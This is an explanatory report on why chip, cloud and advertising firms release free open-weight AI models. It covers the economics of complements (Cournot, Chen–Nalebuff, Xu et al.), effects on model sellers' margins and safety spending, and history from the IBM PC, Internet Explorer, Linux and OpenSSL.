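# Free AI models as a business strategy: effects on rivals' margins, safety spending and release decisions

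## What does it mean to commoditize a complement, and what are the layers of the AI industry?

Commoditizing the complement is a business strategy in which a company drives down the price of a product that customers use together with its own. The company gives up income from that product and expects to earn more from the one it sells. Software companies have used the strategy for decades. In artificial intelligence, a company spends heavily on training a model, the program that produces text, code or images, and then publishes it for anyone to download for free. The chip maker Nvidia and the advertising company Meta are releasing firms, meaning that they have published models but earn most of their money elsewhere. Free models compete directly with the products of model sellers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, labs whose revenue comes mainly from charging for access to their models.

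### Complements, substitutes and the commodity price

A flight to Miami and a hotel room there are complements because people usually buy them together. When fares fall, more people fly to Miami and need a room. A holiday apartment is a substitute for the hotel room, since travellers turn to it when hotels become expensive. The commodity price is what a good sells for when many sellers offer versions that buyers cannot tell apart. If ten airlines fly the route with equally good seats, none can charge much more than it costs to carry a passenger.

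If a traveller will pay at most $500 for a weekend and the flight costs $300, the hotel can charge up to $200. If competition pushes the fare down to $150, the hotel can charge the same traveller up to $350, and people who would have stayed at home at the old fare now come as well. The hotel gains without changing its rooms, provided that it does not compete with many identical hotels.

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, set out this reasoning in "Strategy Letter V", a 2002 essay on his blog, Joel on Software. He wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Spolsky wanted to explain why large listed companies were paying teams of programmers to write software that anyone could copy. He thought they did it because it made them money elsewhere in the business.

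Spolsky added two qualifications that matter for AI. First, he counted the time customers spend installing a program, retraining staff and converting old work as part of its price, even when the program is free. Second, a product is a commodity only when buyers can easily swap one version for another. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell, but he wouldn't switch to a free browser he otherwise liked because it lacked one keyboard shortcut.

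AI models seem to lie somewhere between the hard drive and the browser. Constellation Research's *Why enterprise AI leaders need to bank on open-source LLMs* quotes Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, as calling them "all just commodities" and saying that the cheapest one is the best for his company. Benioff buys models, so he has a reason to talk their price down. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company-research firm, customers move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model does a task best, which suggests that switching is easy but quality still matters to buyers.

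The pseudonymous essayist Gwern later generalized the principle in *Laws of Tech*, which describes a finished product as a stack of layers, each necessary but none sufficient. A smartphone, for example, needs a radio, an operating system and applications. Bargaining power, rather than the technology, determines how the makers of these parts divide what the buyer pays, within two limits. The total cannot exceed what the phone is worth to the buyer, and no layer can sell for long below its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. On this account, a firm does best when it dominates one layer and fosters enough competition in the layers above or below to prevent any rival there from gaining pricing power. Prices in those layers then fall towards marginal cost, the whole product becomes cheaper, demand rises, and most of the gain goes to the dominant firm.

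Firms in a commoditized layer also earn too little to invest much in long-term projects, including research that might threaten the dominant firm. Gwern counts this as an advantage for the dominant firm, but notes that suppliers with little money may be unable to develop what it needs. Apple has apparently had to lend money to hardware makers for this reason. If models became such a layer, safety research would be among the long-term projects at risk, though this is an inference from the theory and needs separate evidence.

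### Related practices

Several other business practices involve low prices or free products, and they differ from commoditization in their aims and likely effects.

Predatory pricing means selling below cost until rivals leave the market and then raising the price of the same product. A firm that commoditizes a complement wants the complement's price to stay low for good. Published models suit this purpose because copies remain in circulation, so the publisher cannot easily start charging for them later, although it can stop publishing new ones. The two strategies are not always easy to distinguish. Microsoft gave away its web browser in the 1990s. In an interview reproduced by Gwern, Harry First, then antitrust bureau chief for the New York Attorney General, said the problem was the exclusion of rivals rather than the zero price.

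Bundling means selling two products as one package. IBM did this when it included software with its mainframes, which left little room for independent software companies. Unlike a bundled product, which comes with the seller's own goods, a published model can run on a competitor's hardware.

A loss leader is a product that a shop sells below cost to draw customers in, such as cheap milk in a supermarket. The price of milk elsewhere need not change. The free version of ChatGPT resembles a loss leader. About 95% of ChatGPT's roughly one billion users pay nothing, according to a Stanford lecture by the investor Apoorv Agrawal that the journalist 赵 (Zhao) reported in *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*. These users all remain on OpenAI's own service, and no competitor can take the model and offer it more cheaply.

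Vertical integration means owning several layers at once. It requires a lot of capital and tolerant antitrust authorities, and it exposes the company to specialised competitors at every layer. Gwern therefore regards commoditization as the cheaper way to reach the same goal, since releasing some intellectual property may be enough. Google does both. It designs chips, runs a cloud business and sells models, and it has published trained models and datasets.

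Finally, some people publish software because they believe that others should be free to study and change it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, appeals to this tradition by describing open-source software as a shared foundation of knowledge for later engineers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta and Palantir among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models, and Anthropic had not signed by then. The signatories may well believe the argument, but it also serves the business interests of many of them. Since conviction and self-interest can lead to the same release, it is more informative to ask whether a company has another product that the free model helps to sell. Stability AI, an image-generation company, had very little else to sell, and Gwern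 writes that such firms have "simply commoditized themselves". It published its models but found few customers for its hosting and customization services, and the gains went to cloud companies, hobbyists and competitors.

### The four layers and who earns money in them

The AI industry can be divided into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. These four layers are enough to show who pays whom, though some analysts add electricity and buildings.

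Chip companies sell the processors that train and run models, and Nvidia dominates this layer. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026.

Cloud companies buy these processors, install them in data centres and rent out computing time. Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure, including ordinary computing and storage, in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion, or about 39% of sales, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Smaller companies can find the business harder. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, took in $3.7 billion in the same quarter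 but made a net loss of $709 million after depreciation and interest, according to company results cited in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026).

Labs in the model layer use this computing power to train models and then charge for access, usually by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens that it reads and $20 per million that it writes. Sacra gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, of which $9.86 billion went on computing and infrastructure. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, or an operating profit of 15% of revenue excluding stock-based pay and charitable contributions. Much of the labs' revenue goes to the cloud layer. *AI利润格局*, by the journalist 高 (Gao), summarises August 2026 estimates by Barclays analysts that large cloud companies receive $35 to $40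 of every $100 in lab revenue for running models and keep $10 to $20 of it as operating profit.

Application companies build the products that people use, such as coding assistants, legal software, search engines and social networks, and make money from subscriptions or advertising. Agrawal put yearly earnings per user at about $100 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $70 for Meta, against $10 for ChatGPT. An advertising company can therefore treat a model as an input and benefit when models become cheaper.

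Estimates of where the profit ends up differ because they count different things. Agrawal calculated that about 75% of the roughly $300 billion in revenue that AI added over two years went to chips. Tunguz assigned 40% of gross profit to applications, 28% to companies that rent out chips and 24% to companies that run models. But Tunguz left out chip makers, counted the rental companies' profit before subtracting depreciation on their chips, and assumed the margin for applications. Agrawal's estimate fits the published accounts better, since they show that Nvidia has a very profitable business to protect, while the model layer has large costs as well as large revenue.

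### Open weights and closed models

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. A developer that releases open weights publishes the file of these numbers, so others can run the model on their own computers, modify it or build products on it. The training data and code may stay private, in which case outsiders learn less than they would from open-source software. Not every open-weight model is free for all purposes. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* describes developers experimenting with licences that claim a share of the revenue from products built on their models.

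A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and customers send requests to it. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies of the weights that people have downloaded.

A free model still costs money to run, whereas serving one more user of ordinary software costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip, so running the model requires many linked chips. Customers can instead pay companies such as Fireworks to run it. Tunguz modelled the economics of running a 552-billion-parameter model, assuming that the operator pays $9 a year per watt of computing capacity and charges its customers $15.

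Competition among companies that run the same free model pushes its price down towards the cost of computing, but not below it. Free models are attractive to chip and cloud companies because customers no longer pay for the model itself, and most of the remaining bill is for computing, which those companies supply.

### Gross margin and safety spending

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers:

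Gross margin = (revenue − direct cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter described above. For a model seller, the direct cost is mostly computing. Suppose a lab charges $20 per million tokens and spends $8 producing them, for a gross margin of 60%. If a free competitor forces the price down to $10 and costs stay the same, the margin drops to 20% and the gross profit per million tokens falls from $12 to $2. The lab would then have to sell six times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit.

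Real margins are harder to establish. Anthropic's computing bill includes spending beyond serving customers, so Sacra warns against deriving a gross margin from it. Barclays estimated that labs' margin on paid use rose from the mid-teens in 2025 to 50–65% or more in 2026. The bank also modelled two hypothetical labs with different product mixes and revenue-sharing agreements, and got adjusted gross margins of 55% and 38%, so comparisons between companies need care.

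Gross profit and investors' money pay for everything else a lab does, including training new models. Some of these costs are hard to cut. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of September 2026, but its customers are free to leave. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) identified this mismatch as a threat to the company's margins. Anthropic does have about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on.

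Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a lab uses to test its models, prevent misuse and study alignment, the problem of making a model behave as its developers intend. It falls under more than one accounting category. A researcher's salary counts as research spending, while a filter that checks every customer's request adds to the cost of serving that customer and directly lowers the gross margin. Some safety measures also reduce sales. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules or terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and enforcing the rules puts that revenue at risk.

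A lab largely decides for itself how much to spend on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the responsible development of AI. This duty leaves room for safety spending but doesn't set an amount. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down to investors its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

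### Four possible effects on model sellers

Free models could affect model sellers' margins, their safety budgets, how fast they develop new models and how willing they are to hold back dangerous capabilities.

The pressure on margins is the most direct of these. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* pointed out that Nvidia can offer powerful models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips, and that this could push down Anthropic's prices. The pressure depends largely on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. A lab faces little of this pressure on tasks that only its model can do and no free model can.

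Thinner margins might in turn reduce safety spending, although a fast-growing lab can have a lower margin and a larger safety budget. The pace of development could rise or fall, because a model seller may hurry to stay ahead of the free alternatives or may earn too little to pay for its next round of training. Holding back means delaying, restricting or cancelling the release of a capability because of its risks. A lab that holds back gives up sales immediately, and if an open-weight model with the same capability appears six months later, the public has gained at most six months of protection.

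## When does it pay a company to give a model away?

Giving a model away pays when the company gains more on its other product than it spends on training. Economists can calculate that gain using a theory nearly two centuries old, if the market meets some fairly strong assumptions.

### Cournot's result

Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, published the theory in 1838. His example was brass, which is made from copper and zinc. If one company controls the copper and another the zinc, and each sets its price separately, brass costs more than if one company owned both. *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008) contrasts this with ordinary competition between sellers of the same good, where customers do better if the sellers stay separate.

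Chips and models can take the place of copper and zinc. Suppose that customers need one unit of computing from a chip firm together with one unit of work from a model, and that neither has any use alone. Call the chip price p and the model price m. The number of units that customers buy is

Q = 100 − (p + m)

and neither firm has any costs. The chip firm's profit is p × (100 − p − m), which is highest when

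p = (100 − m) ÷ 2

The model seller faces the same problem and charges m = (100 − p) ÷ 2. Both equations hold only when each firm charges 33.3. If the model is free, m is zero and the chip firm charges 50.

| | Chip price | Model price | Units sold | Chip firm's profit | Model seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolists | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
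| Free model | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 1,250 |

The chip firm would therefore pay up to 1,389 per period to make the model free. Of that sum, 1,111, or four fifths, is profit that the model seller used to earn. The remaining 278 is new profit, which appears because the total price falls from 66.7 to 50 and sales rise. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, more than doubles, so only the model seller loses.

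The two monopolists would both earn more if they both cut their prices, as Salinger shows with peanut butter and jelly, which the customers in his example buy only in equal amounts. Each monopolist sells 2 million jars at $4, with production costs of $2 a jar, and earns $4 million. If the jelly maker alone cuts its price to $3.20, both firms sell 2.6 million jars, but the jelly maker's profit drops to $3.12 million. If both cut to $3.60, the pair again costs $7.20, so both firms again sell 2.6 million jars, and each earns $4.16 million. Neither will go first, because the firm that cuts gives up part of its margin while both firms gain the extra sales. A free model avoids this problem because it removes one of the two margins without the model seller's consent.

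Cournot's result also holds without the straight-line demand used in the example. *Selling Complementary Goods* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and Nisan, 2017) proves it for demand that falls in any number of steps as the price rises. Suppose two sellers each charge half of a total price that is below what a single owner would charge. Either seller could raise its own price until the total reached the single owner's price. It would then collect more than half of the most revenue the market can yield, which is more than it had before, so the low price can't last.

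Separate sellers can also get stuck at prices that are far worse for everyone. In a market of the kind Babaioff and colleagues describe, one buyer would pay 2 for a model and chips together, and a hundred others would pay 1. If each seller charges 1, only the first buyer buys, and each seller earns 1. Neither seller could bring in the other hundred without cutting its own price to zero. If the model were free, the chip firm could charge 1, sell to all 101 buyers and earn 101. The value of a release therefore depends heavily on how many customers the combined price has kept out.

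Running a model costs something, so the zero in the table is too low. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) shows that two monopolists of this kind earn the same margin even when their costs differ. If each unit of model use costs 10 to supply, each firm earns a margin of 30 and a profit of 900. When the weights are free and many companies can run the model, competition pushes its price down to 10, and the chip firm charges 45 and earns a profit of 2,025. The chip firm's gain from free weights shrinks to 1,125.

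### Products that people want with or without a model

An advertising company is in a different position from a chip firm, because people use a social network whether or not it has an AI model in it. Chen and Nalebuff (2006) study this case in *One-Way Essential Complements*. Their main example is a media player that needs a computer's operating system, which works well without the player.

They assume that people value the essential product at between 0 and 100, and the optional one at between 0 and some other maximum. If that maximum is 50 and two companies set their prices separately, the equations give a price of about 54 for the essential product and 22 for the optional one. The essential product then brings in about 29 per potential customer. If its owner makes its own version of the optional product and gives it away, it can charge 62.5 for the essential product and earn about 39 per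 potential customer.

Buying the rival would bring in no more than releasing a free substitute, because a company that owned both products would also give away the optional one and charge only for the other. The company would therefore pay no more for the rival than it would cost to build a free substitute, which leaves the rival in a weak position when it looks for a buyer.

But a company that owned both products would charge for both once the optional product's maximum value exceeded two thirds of the essential one's. Chen and Nalebuff also found that such a company would never sell the optional product below its production cost. An advertising company could therefore have good reason to publish a modest model that makes its main service more attractive, and later to charge for a model that had become valuable in its own right.

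### When the gain shrinks

The chip firm in Cournot's example can charge 50 only because its customers have no other chip to turn to. If a rival sold an equally good chip for 20, the firm couldn't charge more than that. Facing a model seller, it would charge 20, the model seller would charge 40, and the chip firm would earn 800. With a free model, it would still charge 20 but would sell 80 units and earn 1,600. The release would then be worth 800 to the firm instead of 1,389, and buyers would receive much more of the benefit, since their total price would fall from 60 to 20. If competition pushed the chip price down to cost, the firm would earn nothing with or without a free model.

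Sun Microsystems sold computers, so it made sense for the company to support free software such as Linux. But Sun also developed Java, which lets the same program run on many makes of computer and so made it easier for customers to buy their hardware elsewhere. *Laws of Tech* reproduces Spolsky's verdict that Sun was turning both hardware and software into commodities, which left it with nothing to sell above the commodity price.

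The free model must also be good enough to take customers away from the paid one. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues examined this with Microsoft as the monopolist and two chip makers, Intel and the somewhat weaker AMD, as suppliers of the complement. In the example, suppose customers value the chip with the free model at 40% of what they value it with the paid one. A chip firm that sets its price for users of the free model can then charge 20 and earn 1,000. That is less than the 1,111 it earns alongside the seller of the paid model, so it keeps its price unchanged. The free model affects the chip firm's price only if customers value the chip with it at more than four ninths, or about 44%, of what they value the chip with the paid model.

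At 90%, however, the chip firm can charge about 45 and the model seller only about 5. By this calculation, the chip firm earns about 2,250 and gets about 82% of the gain it would get from a perfect free substitute. A free model can therefore give the chip firm most of that gain without matching the best closed model, at least on tasks that both can do.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues found no stable set of prices between 44% and full equality. The chip firm cuts its price to attract users of the free model, and the model seller then cuts its price to win them back. Once no one uses the free model, the chip firm raises its price and the model seller follows, until the free model becomes attractive again. The theory therefore predicts unsettled prices in a market where free models are close behind the paid ones, but it is little help in predicting what those prices will be at any given moment.

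A weak free complement can even harm the company that hopes to benefit from it. This happens when the company expects a lot of later income from each customer, as Microsoft did from upgrades and office software, and so sets a low price to attract as many as it can. The maker of the better complement can then raise its own price and take part of the gain. Microsoft had good reason to want AMD's chips to be close to Intel's in quality. In the mid-1990s, Intel needed Microsoft's support for MMX, a set of chip instructions for sound and video. Microsoft agreed after Intel licensed the technology to AMD for free.

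### Who receives the extra demand, and who pays for the training

Open weights also run on competitors' hardware, so a release helps the firm's direct rivals too. If two chip firms share the market equally and both charge 50, the free model is worth about 694 to each of them, but only one has paid for the training. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats open models as a form of outsourcing by leading AI companies and asks how much control those companies keep over the businesses that build on the models. That control is worth a good deal of money to a releasing firm, which keeps more of the new demand if the model works best on its own chips or cloud service.

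Moonshot AI had a related problem with Kimi K3. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the company stopped taking new subscribers within days of the release because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Once a model's weights are public, customers its developer can't serve can go to a cloud company with spare capacity.

Share prices offer some evidence on who gains and loses. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that was cheap to run and reportedly cheap to train. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, as investors feared lower demand for chips. Under Cournot's theory, a cheaper complement should instead raise demand for chips, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026. This increase shouldn't be credited to R1, because use of closed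 models also grew rapidly over the period and newer models need more computing for each task.

Kimi K3, which was nearly as good as the best closed models and priced close to them, produced a different pattern in July 2026. Taboga found that shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese labs that depend on their models, fell by 35.1% and 17.1% between 15 and 17 July. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell by 0.7% and 1.3%. This is consistent with companies being better protected when they have another product to sell. The evidence is only suggestive, because company earnings, a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came on the same days. But some of this news would have affected all four Chinese companies alike, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

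A company pays for training up front but gains from the release over time. If a model costs 3,000 to train and stays useful for three periods, the chip firm's gain of 4,167 covers the cost. If a better model replaces it after two periods, the gain is only 2,778 and the release loses money. A release also brings in less when another company already publishes good models. If a chip firm already earns 2,250 thanks to another company's free model that is 90% as good as the paid one, releasing its own perfect substitute would add only about 250. Each company that benefits from free models therefore has some reason to let the others pay for them.

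For the largest companies, even a small effect on profit can matter. Stanford's AI Index, in a figure that Taboga cites, put the computing cost of training Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, at about $170 million. By the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia's revenue had grown to $115.8 billion and its operating income to $77.5 billion, so a 1% rise in operating income would be worth $775 million. This comparison is rough, because the training estimate leaves out staff, earlier research and failed attempts, and the best models now cost more. Nobody can readily observe whether a particular release raises profit by 1%, or at all.

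Cournot's example also leaves out the chips that model sellers buy to train new models, as well as those they use to serve customers. Suppose the model seller had been spending 500 of its 1,111 profit on training chips. The chip firm would then have been earning 1,611 before the release, and the free model would be worth 889 to it instead of 1,389. A chip maker that drove the labs out of business would lose some of its best customers, so it may well prefer free models that only hold down the labs' prices.

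### Partial openness by companies that sell models

Many developers charge for access to their models and still publish some of the weights, tools or documentation. OpenAI, for instance, keeps its leading models closed but has released smaller open-weight ones. Cournot's theory doesn't explain why a company would help others use the product it sells. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) offers an explanation based on how customers learn to work with a model.

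Their theory has two periods. In the first, an established developer is the only supplier. It chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to make its model. Openness here means anything that makes the model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. A deployer, an independent company such as the maker of a coding assistant, then decides how much work to put into adapting the model for its users. More work produces a better application, which people use more. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model at the low fee, and the deployer either stays or switches.

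Openness helps the established developer at first, because the deployer can adapt the model more cheaply and uses it more. But some of the published tools and methods also work with the newcomer's model, which makes it easier to leave. Experience pulls in the opposite direction. By using the model, the deployer learns its strengths and weaknesses, and in the basic version of the theory this knowledge is worthless with any other model. The deployer stays if

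k × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

where k measures how much each unit of use reduces the later cost of adapting the same model.

The established developer has three strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay, even though the model is fairly open. The table gives the results for three values of k, using one of the paper's numerical examples, with fees of 2.5 and 0.5 and full openness of 1.5.

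| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Supplier in second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Newcomer |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Established developer |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Established developer |

Openness falls and then rises as learning becomes more important. When learning matters little, the developer could keep the deployer only by restricting its model severely, and the later income wouldn't make up for the lost sales. Restricting the model becomes worthwhile at a k of about 0.19, where openness drops sharply. As k rises further, the deployer becomes more loyal, so the developer can gradually relax its restrictions. Above about 0.24, cutting the fee is also profitable, because the extra use builds up so much experience that the developer can open the model almost completely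 and still keep the deployer.

This leads to what Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Suppose that k is 0.26 and a government requires full openness. The small increase from 1.41 to 1.50 is enough to make the deployer leave in the second period. The developer then no longer has a reason to build loyalty with a low fee, so it charges 2.5 instead of 0.5, and first-period use drops from 5.4 to 3.1. The deployer does slightly better in the second period because the newcomer's model is now cheaper to adapt, but total welfare, the companies' profits plus the users' benefit, still falls from about 159 to 154.

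The trap seems to require rather special conditions. With these numbers it appears only when k is above roughly 0.257, and the theory's assumptions about competition stop holding at 0.267. When k is 0.24, the same requirement raises welfare from about 134 to 154. The trap also depends heavily on the assumption that experience with one model is useless with another. When Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, using the same numbers, the trap disappears once the learning that carries over has a strength of about 0.005, roughly a fiftieth of the learning specific to the original model. Customers already move work between OpenAI and Anthropic when new versions come out, which suggests that a fair amount of learning carries over. Xu and colleagues also leave the costs of compliance and any effect on safety out of their welfare calculation.

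The theory describes a developer that charges for its model. It leaves out customers who run the weights themselves, other companies that host them, and the developer's other products. Alibaba is the paper's main example, because it publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its own cloud service. The theory therefore explains partial openness by model sellers better than it explains free releases by chip makers. A chip maker loses nothing when a customer switches to another model that runs on the same chips, so it has no reason to hold back the tools that make switching easy.

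## What happened to margins and security when earlier software layers became free?

Software companies have commoditized neighbouring layers since at least the early 1980s. When a product became free, companies that had charged for it generally lost income from it. Security varied much more, because some free products had a wealthy company maintaining them and others depended on a few volunteers.

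Security is the closest parallel in this history to AI safety. Both cost money, and customers can rarely judge either before they buy. Failures also tend to harm people who had no part in the decision, such as patients whose records are stolen through a flaw in their hospital's software.

### The IBM PC and MS-DOS

IBM built its personal computer, launched in 1981, from off-the-shelf parts and published a manual describing how they connected, so other companies could make memory cards, disk drives and printers for it. *Laws of Tech* reproduces Spolsky's account, in which IBM wanted cheap add-ons because they would help it sell more computers.

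Microsoft supplied the operating system for IBM's PC but was careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence. Compaq and hundreds of other manufacturers used IBM's manual to build compatible computers and licensed the same system, MS-DOS, from Microsoft. IBM had already commoditized the add-ons for its PC, and Microsoft's licensing then commoditized the computers themselves. Manufacturers were left with thin margins, while Microsoft collected a fee on each computer sold. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

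Computer makers no longer had to pay to develop their own operating systems. *As Amicus Curiae In Support Of Defendant Microsoft Corporation’s Proposed Conclusions*, a court brief by ACT, a trade group on Microsoft's side, counts this as a benefit to them, since each could rely on Microsoft to build and update Windows, the successor to MS-DOS. Microsoft, in the profitable layer, paid to develop the software that computer makers, in the commodity layer, needed. But Microsoft charged for that software, so the case is better evidence about margins than about who maintains a free product.

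### Internet Explorer and Netscape

Microsoft released the web browser Internet Explorer in July 1995 and never charged for a licence. Netscape, whose Navigator was the leading browser, earned a significant part of its revenue from licences. According to Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's findings of fact in the US antitrust case against Microsoft (US Department of Justice, 2006), Microsoft's own estimates showed Navigator's share of browser use falling from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. By late summer 1998, each had about half. Netscape stopped charging for its browser in January 1998, and in November it agreed to a takeover by the internet provider AOL.

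Giving Internet Explorer away was expensive for Microsoft. According to the findings in the US Department of Justice case, the company spent about $100 million a year developing it and $30 million marketing it. Microsoft also gave up licence fees from internet providers and Apple, and paid AOL a bounty for every subscriber who moved to software containing the browser.

Jackson concluded that Microsoft did this mainly to protect Windows. Most programs ran only on Windows, so people had a strong reason to buy it. If developers began writing programs that ran inside a browser, people could use them on any operating system that had one. In another filing in the case, the US Department of Justice quoted Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, describing Netscape's plan to "commoditize" the layer beneath the browser.

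Microsoft gained from giving away Internet Explorer because doing so kept a substitute for Windows from developing. Cournot's theory, in which a free complement brings in more customers, doesn't fully explain this motive. Navigator made Windows just as useful on the internet as Internet Explorer did, so Jackson rejected the idea that Microsoft was fighting Navigator to raise demand for Windows. A company may therefore give a product away to weaken a potential rival, even if the release brings in few new customers.

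The zero price explains only part of Netscape's decline. Quality also mattered. Internet Explorer's share began to grow faster after version 3.0 came close to Navigator's quality in late 1996, some months before version 4.0 beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews. Microsoft's executives doubted that a free browser of similar quality would win over enough Navigator users, so the company barred computer makers from removing the prominent routes to Internet Explorer and limited how they could feature Navigator. Jackson found that the browsers' shares would have changed far less if Microsoft hadn't used its monopoly power and profits in this way. Netscape's losses are therefore a poor guide to how a free product affects a competitor without such help.

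Microsoft also paid for Internet Explorer's upkeep, though it seems to have worked harder on the browser when it faced competition. It released version 6 in 2001 and version 7 only in 2006, when the free browser Firefox was taking users away. Security fixes were more regular, probably because a security flaw in the browser was also a flaw in Windows. Windows XP, which came with version 6, received monthly security updates until April 2014 (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, 2015).

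### IBM's Linux and Sun's Java

Linux is a free operating system that thousands of programmers have written together. IBM began to support it heavily around 2000, when it was turning into a consulting business. According to Spolsky, IBM was interested because a customer that pays nothing for an operating system has more left to spend on consultants.

Many companies shared the cost of developing Linux. Ars Technica reported in 2014 that HP, Intel, Oracle, Google and Cisco were funding the foundation behind it, and that employees at some of the foundation's corporate backers spent much of their working time writing Linux code. These companies sold servers, chips, software or online services, and many of their products ran on Linux, so a serious fault in it could damage their sales.

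Some profit remained in the free layer, but it came from support. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Red Hat launch $5B Project Lightwell to boost open-source security* (2026) describes how organizations pay to use Red Hat's version of Linux even though Red Hat publishes the code. IBM bought Red Hat in 2019 for about $34 billion. Companies that sold their own server operating systems, such as Sun Microsystems, fared worse.

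Sun made its money from servers and workstations. In the 1980s it developed its own graphics software, NeWS, which might have become the standard for workstations. DEC, a rival computer maker, prevented this by funding a free alternative, the X Window System. *Laws of Tech* quotes the programmer Eric Raymond's view that DEC wanted to move competition back to hardware, where DEC was strong. Sun later used similar methods. It bought the office suite StarOffice and published the code, and paid the software company Ximian to work on a free desktop.

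Java, which Sun released in 1995, threatened both Microsoft and Sun's own hardware sales. Jackson named Java and Navigator as dangers to Windows' hold over developers.

After 2000, many of the internet companies that had bought Sun's servers failed. Others moved to cheaper machines that used Intel-compatible chips and often ran Linux. Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Java made it easier for customers to leave Sun, but it was probably not the main cause of the company's decline, since the cheaper machines would have attracted them anyway. Although Java was widely adopted, it brought Sun too little income to make up for the lost hardware sales. Sun paid for most of Java's early development, which gave its customers and competitors a well-made product.

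### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of ready-made code that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Volunteers maintained it, and large companies built it into their products and services, but no company published it to help sell another product.

Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's money, described the project's finances in an April 2014 post that Zeus News reproduced. The OpenSSL Software Foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Most of its income came from contract work at $250 an hour. Customers paid for particular features, and very few paid for code review or maintenance. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job. The foundation also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out. ACM Queue calculated that the donations would buy about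 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year, for a library of more than half a million lines.

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed on 7 April 2014, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and the private keys that protect its traffic. Halderman, Bailey and colleagues estimated that it affected 24% to 55% of popular websites that used encryption. The code had been public for two years before anyone reported the flaw. Marquess pointed out that multinational companies and government agencies with huge resources had used the code throughout that time.

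The industry responded within weeks. On 24 April the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for important free software. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that the total had reached $5.4 million by the end of May, after five more companies joined. OpenSSL had to share the money with other projects. The original pledges came to $1.3 million a year, about 1% of what Microsoft had spent each year developing and marketing its browser.

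Even this modest sum made a large difference to such a small project. The fund paid Henson and another leading developer, Andy Polyakov, and made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them with full-time funding.

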